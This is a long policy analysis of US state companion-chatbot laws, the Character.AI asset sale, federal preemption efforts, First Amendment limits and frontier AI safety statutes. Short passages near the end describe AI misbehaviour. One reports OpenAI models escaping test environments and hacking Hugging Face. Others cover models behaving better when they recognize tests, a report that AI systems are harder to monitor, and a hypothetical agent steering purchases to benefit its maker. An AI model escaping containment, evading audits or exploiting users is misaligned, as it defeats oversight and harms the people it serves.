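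The dispute grew in November, when Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder for its platform (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of Character.AI's debts, and the contract did not limit what the buyer could do with users' chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

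By then 42 attorneys general had joined the objection. They argue that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information for money, and that nobody may transfer the platform without the safeguards "that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require". This is the only major state action of 2026 that clearly invokes companion chatbot laws, and it does so to set conditions on a sale rather than to seek a penalty.

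Of those laws, only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force, and the attorneys general of all three states had joined the objection. SB 243 relies on private suits and has no civil penalties, so California's attorney general had good reason to cite other laws too.

*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24, after Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder. The states had asked the court to reject that bidder. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform for over $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general had asked that at least children's conversations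 be excluded, so their pressure very likely had some effect.

This exclusion has the same weakness as many of the rules for minors. A 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old may look like an adult in the company's records, so her chats could go to the buyer. Deleting or withholding chats also does not remove what the company's models learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built the models. He pointed to a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with children's data.

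The court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are scheduled for December 7 and 8. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31. Companion laws in Colorado, Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, so the new owner would have to comply with them almost immediately.

### A legal strategy that had already worked

The clearest example of states learning from a result comes from lawsuits rather than chatbot rules. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children. Two months later, eight states sued OpenAI on a similar theory, the type that Zweifel-Keegan says had succeeded against Meta.

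The settlement cannot have prompted the whole wave of suits, since Kentucky and Florida had sued before it. It probably made further suits more attractive, because states could see that a large technology company would pay and change its products. If so, states learned that the legal strategy could succeed, but not whether the new safety measures help children, which nobody could have measured within two months.

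Political learning among legislators is harder to document, but the timing is consistent with it. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 before Connecticut dropped a similar test, and by April 2026 sponsors could see that governors of both parties were signing chatbot bills.

States' learning about harm is by far the best documented. It appears in the committee analyses, in testimony about particular deaths and in complaints that quote chat logs. It also spread quickly between states, because reports of a death in Florida or California gave legislators everywhere the same information. But states can respond to the same event independently, so this learning does not show that one state's law influenced another's.

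### Colorado's rules as a shared guide

States may eventually learn from each other through the rules that put these laws into practice. Colorado's attorney general began collecting comments soon after Governor Jared Polis signed HB 1263, and accepted them until July 13, 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says it filed draft rules on August 11 for both the chatbot law and a separate law on automated decisions. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the chatbot rules are meant to clarify how operators must protect users and report each year to the attorney general.

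The department scheduled a public hearing for October 26. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the proposed rules would take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the law, and that people who wanted to influence a redraft had until September 4 to comment. The law firm also warned that the rules would create more work for companies than the statutes suggest. Rulemaking can therefore make a law stricter or more lenient after the legislature passes it.

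Colorado's answers could matter elsewhere because other states use similar terms. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also regulate conversational AI services, and Georgia refers to "commercially reasonable" ways of estimating age. An interpretation by Colorado's attorney general would not bind courts in those states. But a company that builds an age check to satisfy Colorado may well use it in Georgia, and Georgia's attorney general might accept it as reasonable. The states' rules would then become more alike in practice without new legislation.

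That would still be emulation unless someone tested whether the age check worked. Colorado's annual reports could help with this. According to BillTrack50's summary of the law, operators must describe their crisis protocols and safeguards, and the attorney general's office will publish the information. Researchers could use the reports with California's referral counts to compare what operators do in a crisis with how often they do it.

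The comparison will only work if operators count referrals the same way. If a user mentions self-harm in five messages and sees the hotline number each time, one company might report five referrals and another might report one.

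## Pressure from the federal government and the courts

Colorado's rules could make state laws more alike after those laws pass. Signals from the federal government can do so earlier, while legislators are still deciding which bills to introduce.

Suppose two legislatures each have time for one AI bill, either a broad one on AI in hiring and lending or a narrow one on children and chatbots. The president threatens to withhold $50 million from any state whose AI laws he considers excessive. If legislators think the chance of losing the money is 10 percent with the broad bill and 1 percent with the narrow one, the expected loss is $5 million for the broad bill and $500,000 for the narrow one. Both legislatures may well choose the chatbot bill without knowing what the other is doing.

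A signal like this is a common shock, so it can explain why many states took up the same subject in the same year, but not why they chose three hours between reminders.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, a few weeks before most legislatures began their 2026 sessions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for one "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of fifty state ones. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits, money and a proposal to Congress.

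The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal program that extends high-speed internet, but could still use BEAD money to build networks. Agencies also had to consider whether to give other grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

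The exception for child safety is in a later section, which told two presidential advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was not to preempt laws on child safety, most rules on data center infrastructure, or states' own purchases and use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exception. A state that passed a chatbot law for children could therefore expect the president's proposal to Congress to exempt that law, but the state could still face a lawsuit or lose broadband money.

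The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information. Every companion chatbot law requires a notice, and some require reports, so an official hostile to these laws could have put them on the list.

The Justice Department challenged a different kind of law, Colorado's AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems and which the order itself criticizes. In April 2026 the department joined a suit against the act by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

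Colorado then rewrote the act before any court had ruled. On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's original act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast noted that, as of late November, none of the federal government's main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

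### Whether the exception steered legislators

MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) argues that federal pressure discouraged other state AI bills, while the exception "paved the way" for chatbot laws in states of both parties. Colorado is the best example, because Polis signed the weaker AI Act and then, fifteen days later, the state's companion chatbot law. But legislators had amended the AI Act before the president's order, so federal pressure was not its only problem.

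Senators Bostar of Nebraska and Padilla of California gave other reasons for their chatbot bills, such as troubling events and how fast AI is changing. Politicians may not want to admit choosing a subject because it was safe, so the senators' silence about the exception is only weak evidence against MultiState's claim.

The content of the bills is a better test of whether the exception steered legislators toward children. If it did, bills that stayed within the exception should have passed more often than those that also covered adults. Timed reminders are convenient for this comparison because it is easy to identify who receives them. Gluck and Fryc list sixteen state bills from 2026 that set a fixed interval for the reminder and had either become law or failed by August. Nine required the reminder for all users, and six of those became law (67 percent). The other seven required it only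 for minors, and four of those became law (57 percent).

The difference means little with so few bills, but it is the opposite of what MultiState's claim predicts. Georgia's legislators even extended their reminder from minors to everyone during the session. A sponsor could still have used a bill's rules for children as political cover for the rest of it, and this count would not show that.

The exception was not enough to get Utah's HB 438 passed. The bill, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, proposed hourly reminders for minors to take a break, which falls well within the exception. It passed at least one chamber and then died. Lack of time or objections to its details could have stopped it as easily as federal pressure.

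Some laws outside the exception also passed. Four states banned AI therapy in 2026 for patients of all ages, and Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, whether adults or children.

The exception may have mattered most to Republicans, because it let them support a chatbot law without opposing their president. Democratic governors signed both companion chatbot laws of 2025, while Republican governors signed four of the ten new ones in 2026. But Utah's mental health chatbot law, which had a Republican sponsor, took effect seven months before Trump signed the order. The deaths and lawsuits had already given lawmakers reasons to act, and the exception probably made them less hesitant.

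### The bills in Congress

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress requires a reminder every three hours. If this were a floor, Georgia could keep its hourly reminder for minors, but a ceiling would let operators there remind minors only every three hours.

None of the main federal chatbot bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

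| Bill | Furthest stage | Main chatbot rule | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House, June 29 | Parental controls, notice every three hours | Allowed |
| CHATBOT Act | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee, August 5 | Parent-run accounts for children, parental consent for teenagers | Disputed |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee, August 5 | Notice to minors that the chatbot is not human | Unclear |
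| GUARD Act | Cleared Senate Judiciary Committee | National standards for companion chatbots | At risk |

The KIDS Act covers much more than chatbots. It passed the House by 267 votes to 117, just over the two-thirds required under the fast-track procedure. Republicans had approved a version in committee without Democratic votes, and a compromise in June changed its preemption clause to allow stricter state laws. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the change, called the act "a floor, not the ceiling" (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026)).

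In August the Senate commerce committee approved four child safety bills of its own, including the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. Several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the CHATBOT Act in April, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill would let parents limit a child's time with a chatbot, turn off its memory and read every conversation. State attorneys general could sue under the act, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. ACT, a technology trade group, called the bill a workable start in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026), but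 made improving its preemption clause "a high priority". This suggests the bill, as introduced, left more state law in place than companies wanted.

The KIDS Act is the most likely example of a policy spreading from the states to Congress. According to Gluck and Fryc, it requires a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Assemblymember Vanel proposed the same rule in New York a year before the House committee approved the act. Three hours is an arbitrary interval, so it most likely came from a state law or a draft based on one. Parental controls and rules against chatbot romance with minors are much weaker evidence of borrowing, because anyone who had read about the deaths might have thought of them.

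Another House bill would affect state AI laws more generally. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that an early draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. The later, narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI.

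Most of the chatbot laws would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. But a company that both develops models and runs a chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, could argue that a state rule requiring reports on adult users regulates it as a developer. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment restricts laws that forbid speech and laws that force companies to speak. Chatbot laws do both, but courts are more lenient toward some requirements than others.

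Factual notices are legally the safest. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers state in their advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. States may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human should meet this test easily. New York made its notice safer by dropping Vanel's sentence that a companion cannot feel human emotion. Reminders to take a break, which California, Hawaii and Oregon require, are riskier because they give advice.

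Cases about social media will test how far states can go in requiring companies to state more than plain facts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, is challenging laws that require mental health warnings on social media. In its California suit, NetChoice argues that the state may not make companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). NetChoice also sued New York in November, and a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

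Rules on content usually have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. The research on heavy chatbot use and loneliness has the same weakness. A court may ask for evidence that chatbot laws work, even though legislators could pass them without it.

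Rules against exposing minors to sexual material are easier to defend in court because states have more power to keep such material from children. Washington's rule against excessive praise is harder to defend, since flattery is ordinarily legal.

States could avoid some of these problems if a chatbot's output did not count as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Setzer family's case against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide the question.

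Age checks raise a different problem, because adults must also prove their age to use a service. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny but still forbids burdening much more speech than necessary. However, the Texas law keeps minors from material they have no right to see, while most of what a chatbot tells a 15-year-old is legal for her to read.

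NetChoice says it has successfully challenged "identity mandate" laws in courts across the country. Its vice president Amy Bos, quoted by ArcaMax, argues that the CHATBOT Act applies the same unlawful approach to AI tools. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also objects that the bill would lock default settings at their most restrictive level. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation post *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, McKinney (2026) said all four of the Senate committee's bills would censor speech and invade privacy.

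A law can lead to age checks without mentioning them. Joe Mullin of the same foundation warned that the KIDS Act's knowledge standard would push companies to collect identity documents or scan faces, Roll Call reported. The same argument applies to the states that adopted stricter knowledge standards than California's. Those standards gave opponents a better argument that the laws burden adults.

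### Lawsuits and careful drafting

No company seems to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026. The nearest case is xAI's First Amendment suit against Minnesota, which bans AI tools that make fake nude images and sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order blocking the law on July 29, three days before it took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. In September she also denied a longer-lasting order, without deciding whether the law was likely constitutional, and xAI appealed.

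Waiting to sue could be a problem for companies that want to stop the chatbot laws due to take effect in January 2027. Oregon enacted its law in March 2026, so a company that sued in December would have waited about eight months. A company can still raise the First Amendment in its defense once an attorney general enforces a law against it.

The People-First Chatbot Bill, the advocacy groups' model bill, was written with such suits in mind. Its notes, published by EPIC, mention recent industry lawsuits and say the bill was drafted "to withstand constitutional challenges". They do not explain how, but several of the bill's features may help. The notice it requires is purely factual, and it treats chatbots as products. Most of its rules protect users of all ages, which reduces the need for age checks. It also has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes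 down one part.

Treating chatbots as products may not be enough to protect a law, because if a chatbot's words caused the injury, the company can still argue that the state is punishing speech. Severability is more dependable. If a court blocked the rules on romantic role-play, an operator would still have to run a crisis protocol.

### One national rule or several state ones

The executive order argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. Gluck and Fryc also call chatbot rules "increasingly fragmented", although the twelve companion laws have much in common.

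An operator can often comply with every state's law by following the strictest rule. For example, it satisfies all twelve reminder rules if it tells all users every hour that the chatbot is not human and suggests a break. In practice, the strictest state then sets the rule for everyone, and users in lenient states see reminders their legislators never required.

Differing definitions and reporting requirements are harder to combine. Suppose checking a product against one state's law and preparing the reports it requires costs $20,000 a year. Doing this for twelve states would cost $240,000, a trivial expense for OpenAI but one that could pay for two engineers at a startup. A common definition and reporting form would remove much of that cost without forcing states to agree on how to protect children.

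The best argument for state variation is that some states may find better rules than others. That requires the rules to differ and someone to measure the results. Copying has already reduced the variety. The hourly reminders for minors are an alternative to the usual interval, and a federal ceiling of three hours would end that experiment before anyone had studied it. It would also give the whole country an interval that no legislature is known to have justified.

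States also act sooner. Twelve had companion laws before Congress passed one, and state attorneys general have used older laws as well, most recently when California sued OpenAI in November (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026)), but this does not necessarily mean they want to give up state laws.

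A federal floor with common definitions would therefore be better than a ceiling, at least until there is evidence about which rules work. Courts would still have to make some hard comparisons. From July 2027, California will require chatbots to end a child's session after one hour by default, but it will require only "periodic" notices that the chatbot is AI. If a parent turns off the time limit, a court would have to decide whether California's law protects the child more or less than a federal rule requiring a reminder every three hours.

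## What the pattern implies for more capable AI systems

The best-known argument for letting states set their own policies comes from Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that restricted who could sell ice. Brandeis, dissenting, wrote that one "courageous" state could "serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. On this view, the twelve companion chatbot laws are experiments, and legislators dealing with more capable AI systems can adopt whatever worked.

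In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that states would run enough experiments, because a politician seeking reelection does better to let another state go first. The politician who goes first takes the blame if the experiment fails, while other states can copy it for free if it succeeds. Suppose a proper trial of crisis referrals costs $3 million and the results would be worth $1 million to each of twelve states. Together the states would gain a net $9 million, but a state that paid for the trial alone would lose $2 million, so each waits for another to pay.

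Strumpf (2002), in *Decentralization and Policy Innovation*, found that this problem is worst when a policy would work about equally well everywhere. Each state can then learn as much from another state's trial as from its own, and one central government would experiment more than separate states do. Chatbot laws fit that description because the same chatbots reach users in every state.

Rose-Ackerman's argument can still hold even though twelve states passed chatbot laws in about sixteen months, because passing a law costs a state little. Operators pay for compliance, and the governor gets credit on the day of signing. Measuring the result is the expensive part of an experiment, and no state is known to have paid for that yet.

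### From chatbots to stronger systems

The history of the chatbot laws supports a gloomy forecast for laws on more capable AI. The argument has three premises:

1. States pass laws faster than evidence about those laws arrives.
2. Legislators define a product by its form, such as whether it sustains a relationship, and products change form.
3. States act after visible harm to particular people.

If all three patterns hold for more capable systems, states will copy untested rules that miss new kinds of product, and will do so only after someone has been hurt. Legislators can correct such mistakes when the harm is common and easy to see, but will find this much harder when the harm is rare, severe or difficult to notice.

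California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on the most capable models, so there are real statutes to test the argument against.

### How New York came to match California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on September 29, 2025, two weeks before the companion chatbot law SB 243. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

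A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes her opening proposal as nearly identical to the California law. The sponsors, Senator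 Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The table compares the versions and is based on the statutes, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and, for Illinois, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

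| Provision | California SB 53 | New York, original | New York, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of a large developer | Revenue | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
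| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The sponsors won some things back through changes to single words. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. The largest loss was the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so none of the three states will now learn how such a ban works.

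The companies' position changed over this period. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) argued that states should encourage developers to work with national agencies, which could do testing "that a state simply cannot do". By May 2026 its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had a plan he called "reverse federalism", in which large states would "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" (Bordelon, 2026, *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Politico). In June OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law, including those in the Illinois bill, which was not yet signed (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

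Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois law has the same reporting deadline and penalties as New York's, and whistleblower rules like California's. It also requires an outside audit, which the other two states had considered and dropped. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

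*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of New York's audits to negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Illinois kept its audits despite strong lobbying by technology companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it, the Daily Herald reported.

Two other states, Michigan (HB 4668) and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Connecticut took up only one part of the subject, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Taft notes that this protection is in SB 5, the act that also contains the state's companion chatbot rules.

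### Rare harms leave little evidence

The first premise holds for the frontier laws. Hochul proposed California's text before SB 53 had taken effect, and she signed the final version twelve weeks after it did. Illinois followed six months after SB 53 took effect. California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

Even a long wait would produce little evidence about whether a law prevents catastrophes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is then about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. Legislators who saw no catastrophe in those ten years could conclude almost nothing about whether the law had halved the risk.

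Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. If a law cut dangerous incidents from 20 a year to 10, two years of honest counts would probably be enough to show the drop. But under California's law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

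In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Forkast. If nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive OpenAI in the way the law describes, California law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. New York copied California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word, so the incident could be missing from both states' figures.

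### Thresholds instead of product types

The frontier laws do not rely on the second premise, because computing power and revenue do not depend on what a product looks like. Their thresholds can still miss dangerous models. Suppose a startup with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold. In California and New York, it must publish a short report on the model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The civil penalties for breaking these reporting duties apply only to large developers.

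New York's original bill would probably have covered the startup as a large developer, because it measured developers by their spending on computing. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amendments removed both provisions. California's legislature admitted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

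### Agents that browse and buy

The form of a product matters a lot under the chatbot laws. One example is a personal agent that plans a user's week, compares prices, pays with her card and emails her landlord.

An agent that only runs errands would not count as a companion chatbot in New York and Oregon, because it does not ask about the user's emotions. It might count in California, Washington and Connecticut if it is friendly and remembers the user.

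The four states with the broader definition seem the most likely to cover the agent. Even there, its maker could have a defense. Iowa's law, in Taft's summary, applies to services whose "primary purpose" is simulating human conversation, and the maker could argue that the agent's primary purpose is to complete tasks. Oregon's discarded first draft, which covered nearly all AI software, would have avoided this problem.

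Coverage would do little for the user anyway. A reminder every three hours is useless if the agent works while she sleeps. A crisis protocol applies to what she says about herself, not to what the agent buys. A companion law gives no notice to her landlord, who may believe he is corresponding with her. Maine's disclosure law protects consumers from a business's chatbot, but here the consumer is using the chatbot to deal with a business.

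*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) found that companions and assistants often use the same machinery with different settings. The researchers read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companion systems and four assistants. Both kinds stored memories, activated on a timer and contacted users first. The assistants used these functions to continue tasks. The companions more often recorded guesses about the user and the relationship, and treated the relationship itself as a reason to send a message.

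A developer could therefore turn an assistant into a companion, or the reverse, by changing its instructions. Feng and colleagues also found that in some systems program code enforces a limit such as "do not message me tonight", while in others the model is only instructed to respect it. Users cannot see the difference in conversation. The researchers did not run the software and could not inspect commercial products, so the study is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

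The findings support rules about an AI agent's functions, such as what it may remember, when it may contact someone and what it may spend. For example, a law could require the agent's code to enforce a spending limit, whether the product is marketed as a companion or an assistant.

There is currently a wide gap between frontier laws and companion chatbot laws. If an AI agent wrongly spent $400 for each of a million users, the $400 million loss would be below the frontier laws' threshold, even if a court treated it as a single incident. The nearest companion rules, in Washington and Connecticut, prohibit chatbots from soliciting gifts from minors to save a relationship. For most users, an attorney general would have to rely on general consumer protection law.

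### Acting before anyone is hurt

The third premise is too strong, because legislators can act on a forecast. California and New York passed frontier AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe. After Governor Newsom vetoed a broader frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was an attempt to carry out their recommendations.

They may get a weaker law that way. A later California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". New York's act expressly bars private suits under it, and only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. By contrast, injured users can sue under the companion chatbot laws of California and Oregon. Grieving parents probably helped the sponsors of those laws win stronger terms, though the frontier developers' greater resources could also explain the difference.

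Twelve states have companion laws and only three have frontier laws. Part of this gap may exist because a single frontier law can serve people everywhere. Anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California, so Ohio's legislators have less reason to pass their own law. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that visible harm matters than it looks.

Harms that nobody notices are the hardest case. Suppose a shopping agent steers users toward sellers who pay its maker, and this raises prices by 3 percent. A household that spends $10,000 a year through the agent loses $300 without noticing, so no one from it will testify at a hearing. State AI committees could look for such problems, but *Regulating AI* found that their reports stressed benefits and usually discussed risks only briefly.

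### Laws that would produce evidence

Legislators could write laws so that the next state has something to learn from. Five designs look useful, and versions of each already exist.

Different start dates let researchers compare people who have a protection with people who do not have it yet. According to WashU Law, Oregon's companion law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Idaho's on July 1. For the six months in between, researchers could compare calls to crisis lines in the two neighboring states. Nobody planned this comparison, and it will fail if operators apply Oregon's rules everywhere. A planned comparison would assign operators to early and late dates at random, but some users would go without protection for longer. Illinois also staggers its duties, with registration in 2027 and audits in 2028, but all existing large developers start together, so there is no comparison group.

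Standard incident reports would let states combine their figures. California and New York already define incidents in nearly the same way, and each can accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. But both states will publish only anonymous totals, so if each reports four incidents, a reader cannot tell whether there were four in all or eight. A shared reference number for each incident would solve this with little work. Adding near misses would take more work, because companies would have to investigate many harmless events, and some might stop looking for them. Rhode Island's companion chatbot law, like California's, requires yearly reports on how often crisis protocols were triggered, so the two states could share a form.

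Researcher access matters because totals do not explain why something went wrong. Illinois requires developers to publish their audit reports with sensitive parts removed, and a June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 would have let the attorney general share confidential audits with researchers. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. The main risk is to privacy, because chat logs about suicide or abuse can identify a person even without a name. A state would therefore need to vet researchers and control how they handle the data.

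An agency with rulemaking power can act on evidence without waiting for a new statute. Cooley notes that New York's new AI office can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power California's agency lacks. Colorado's attorney general is already using such a power to make rules for chatbots. This flexibility leaves companies uncertain about what the law will require next year. It also creates a risk for users, since a later administration could use the same power to weaken the rules.

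A scheduled review forces someone to look at a law again. California's technology department must assess every year whether SB 53's definitions still fit the most advanced models and well-resourced developers, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends. Reviews take staff time, and legislators can ignore them. California's review is also limited to whether the law covers the right companies, so it doesn't assess whether the law makes anyone safer.

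New York and Illinois partly address Rose-Ackerman's problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million and state taxpayers would pay nothing. Other states could still use the results for free, but New York would have less reason to avoid producing them.

Audits can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. An Illinois auditor could correctly find that a company ran every test it had promised, and the tests could still give a false picture of how the model acts in use. Monitoring the model after its release may not fill the gap. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible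 to monitor are weakening. The finding is based on the institute's tests of models before release.

### When quick copying is the better choice

Supporters of quick copying can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an acceptable rule protects people during the years it would take to find a better one, and that matching rules are cheaper to follow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that three states have created "essentially a national framework" without Congress. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate those states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

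Delaying a rule can do harm even when nobody knows whether it works. Suppose a rule costs companies $5 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of preventing $50 million in harm each year. Its expected net benefit is $10 million a year, so a state that waits two years for evidence gives up an expected $20 million.

This reasoning is strongest for rules that are cheap, easy to repeal and unlikely to hurt anyone. Incident reports and published safety plans qualify, and they also provide evidence for later laws. A basic crisis referral probably qualifies too. The reasoning is weaker for hourly reminders and bans on AI therapy, which could do harm. If those rules are mistakes, every state that copies them repeats the mistake.

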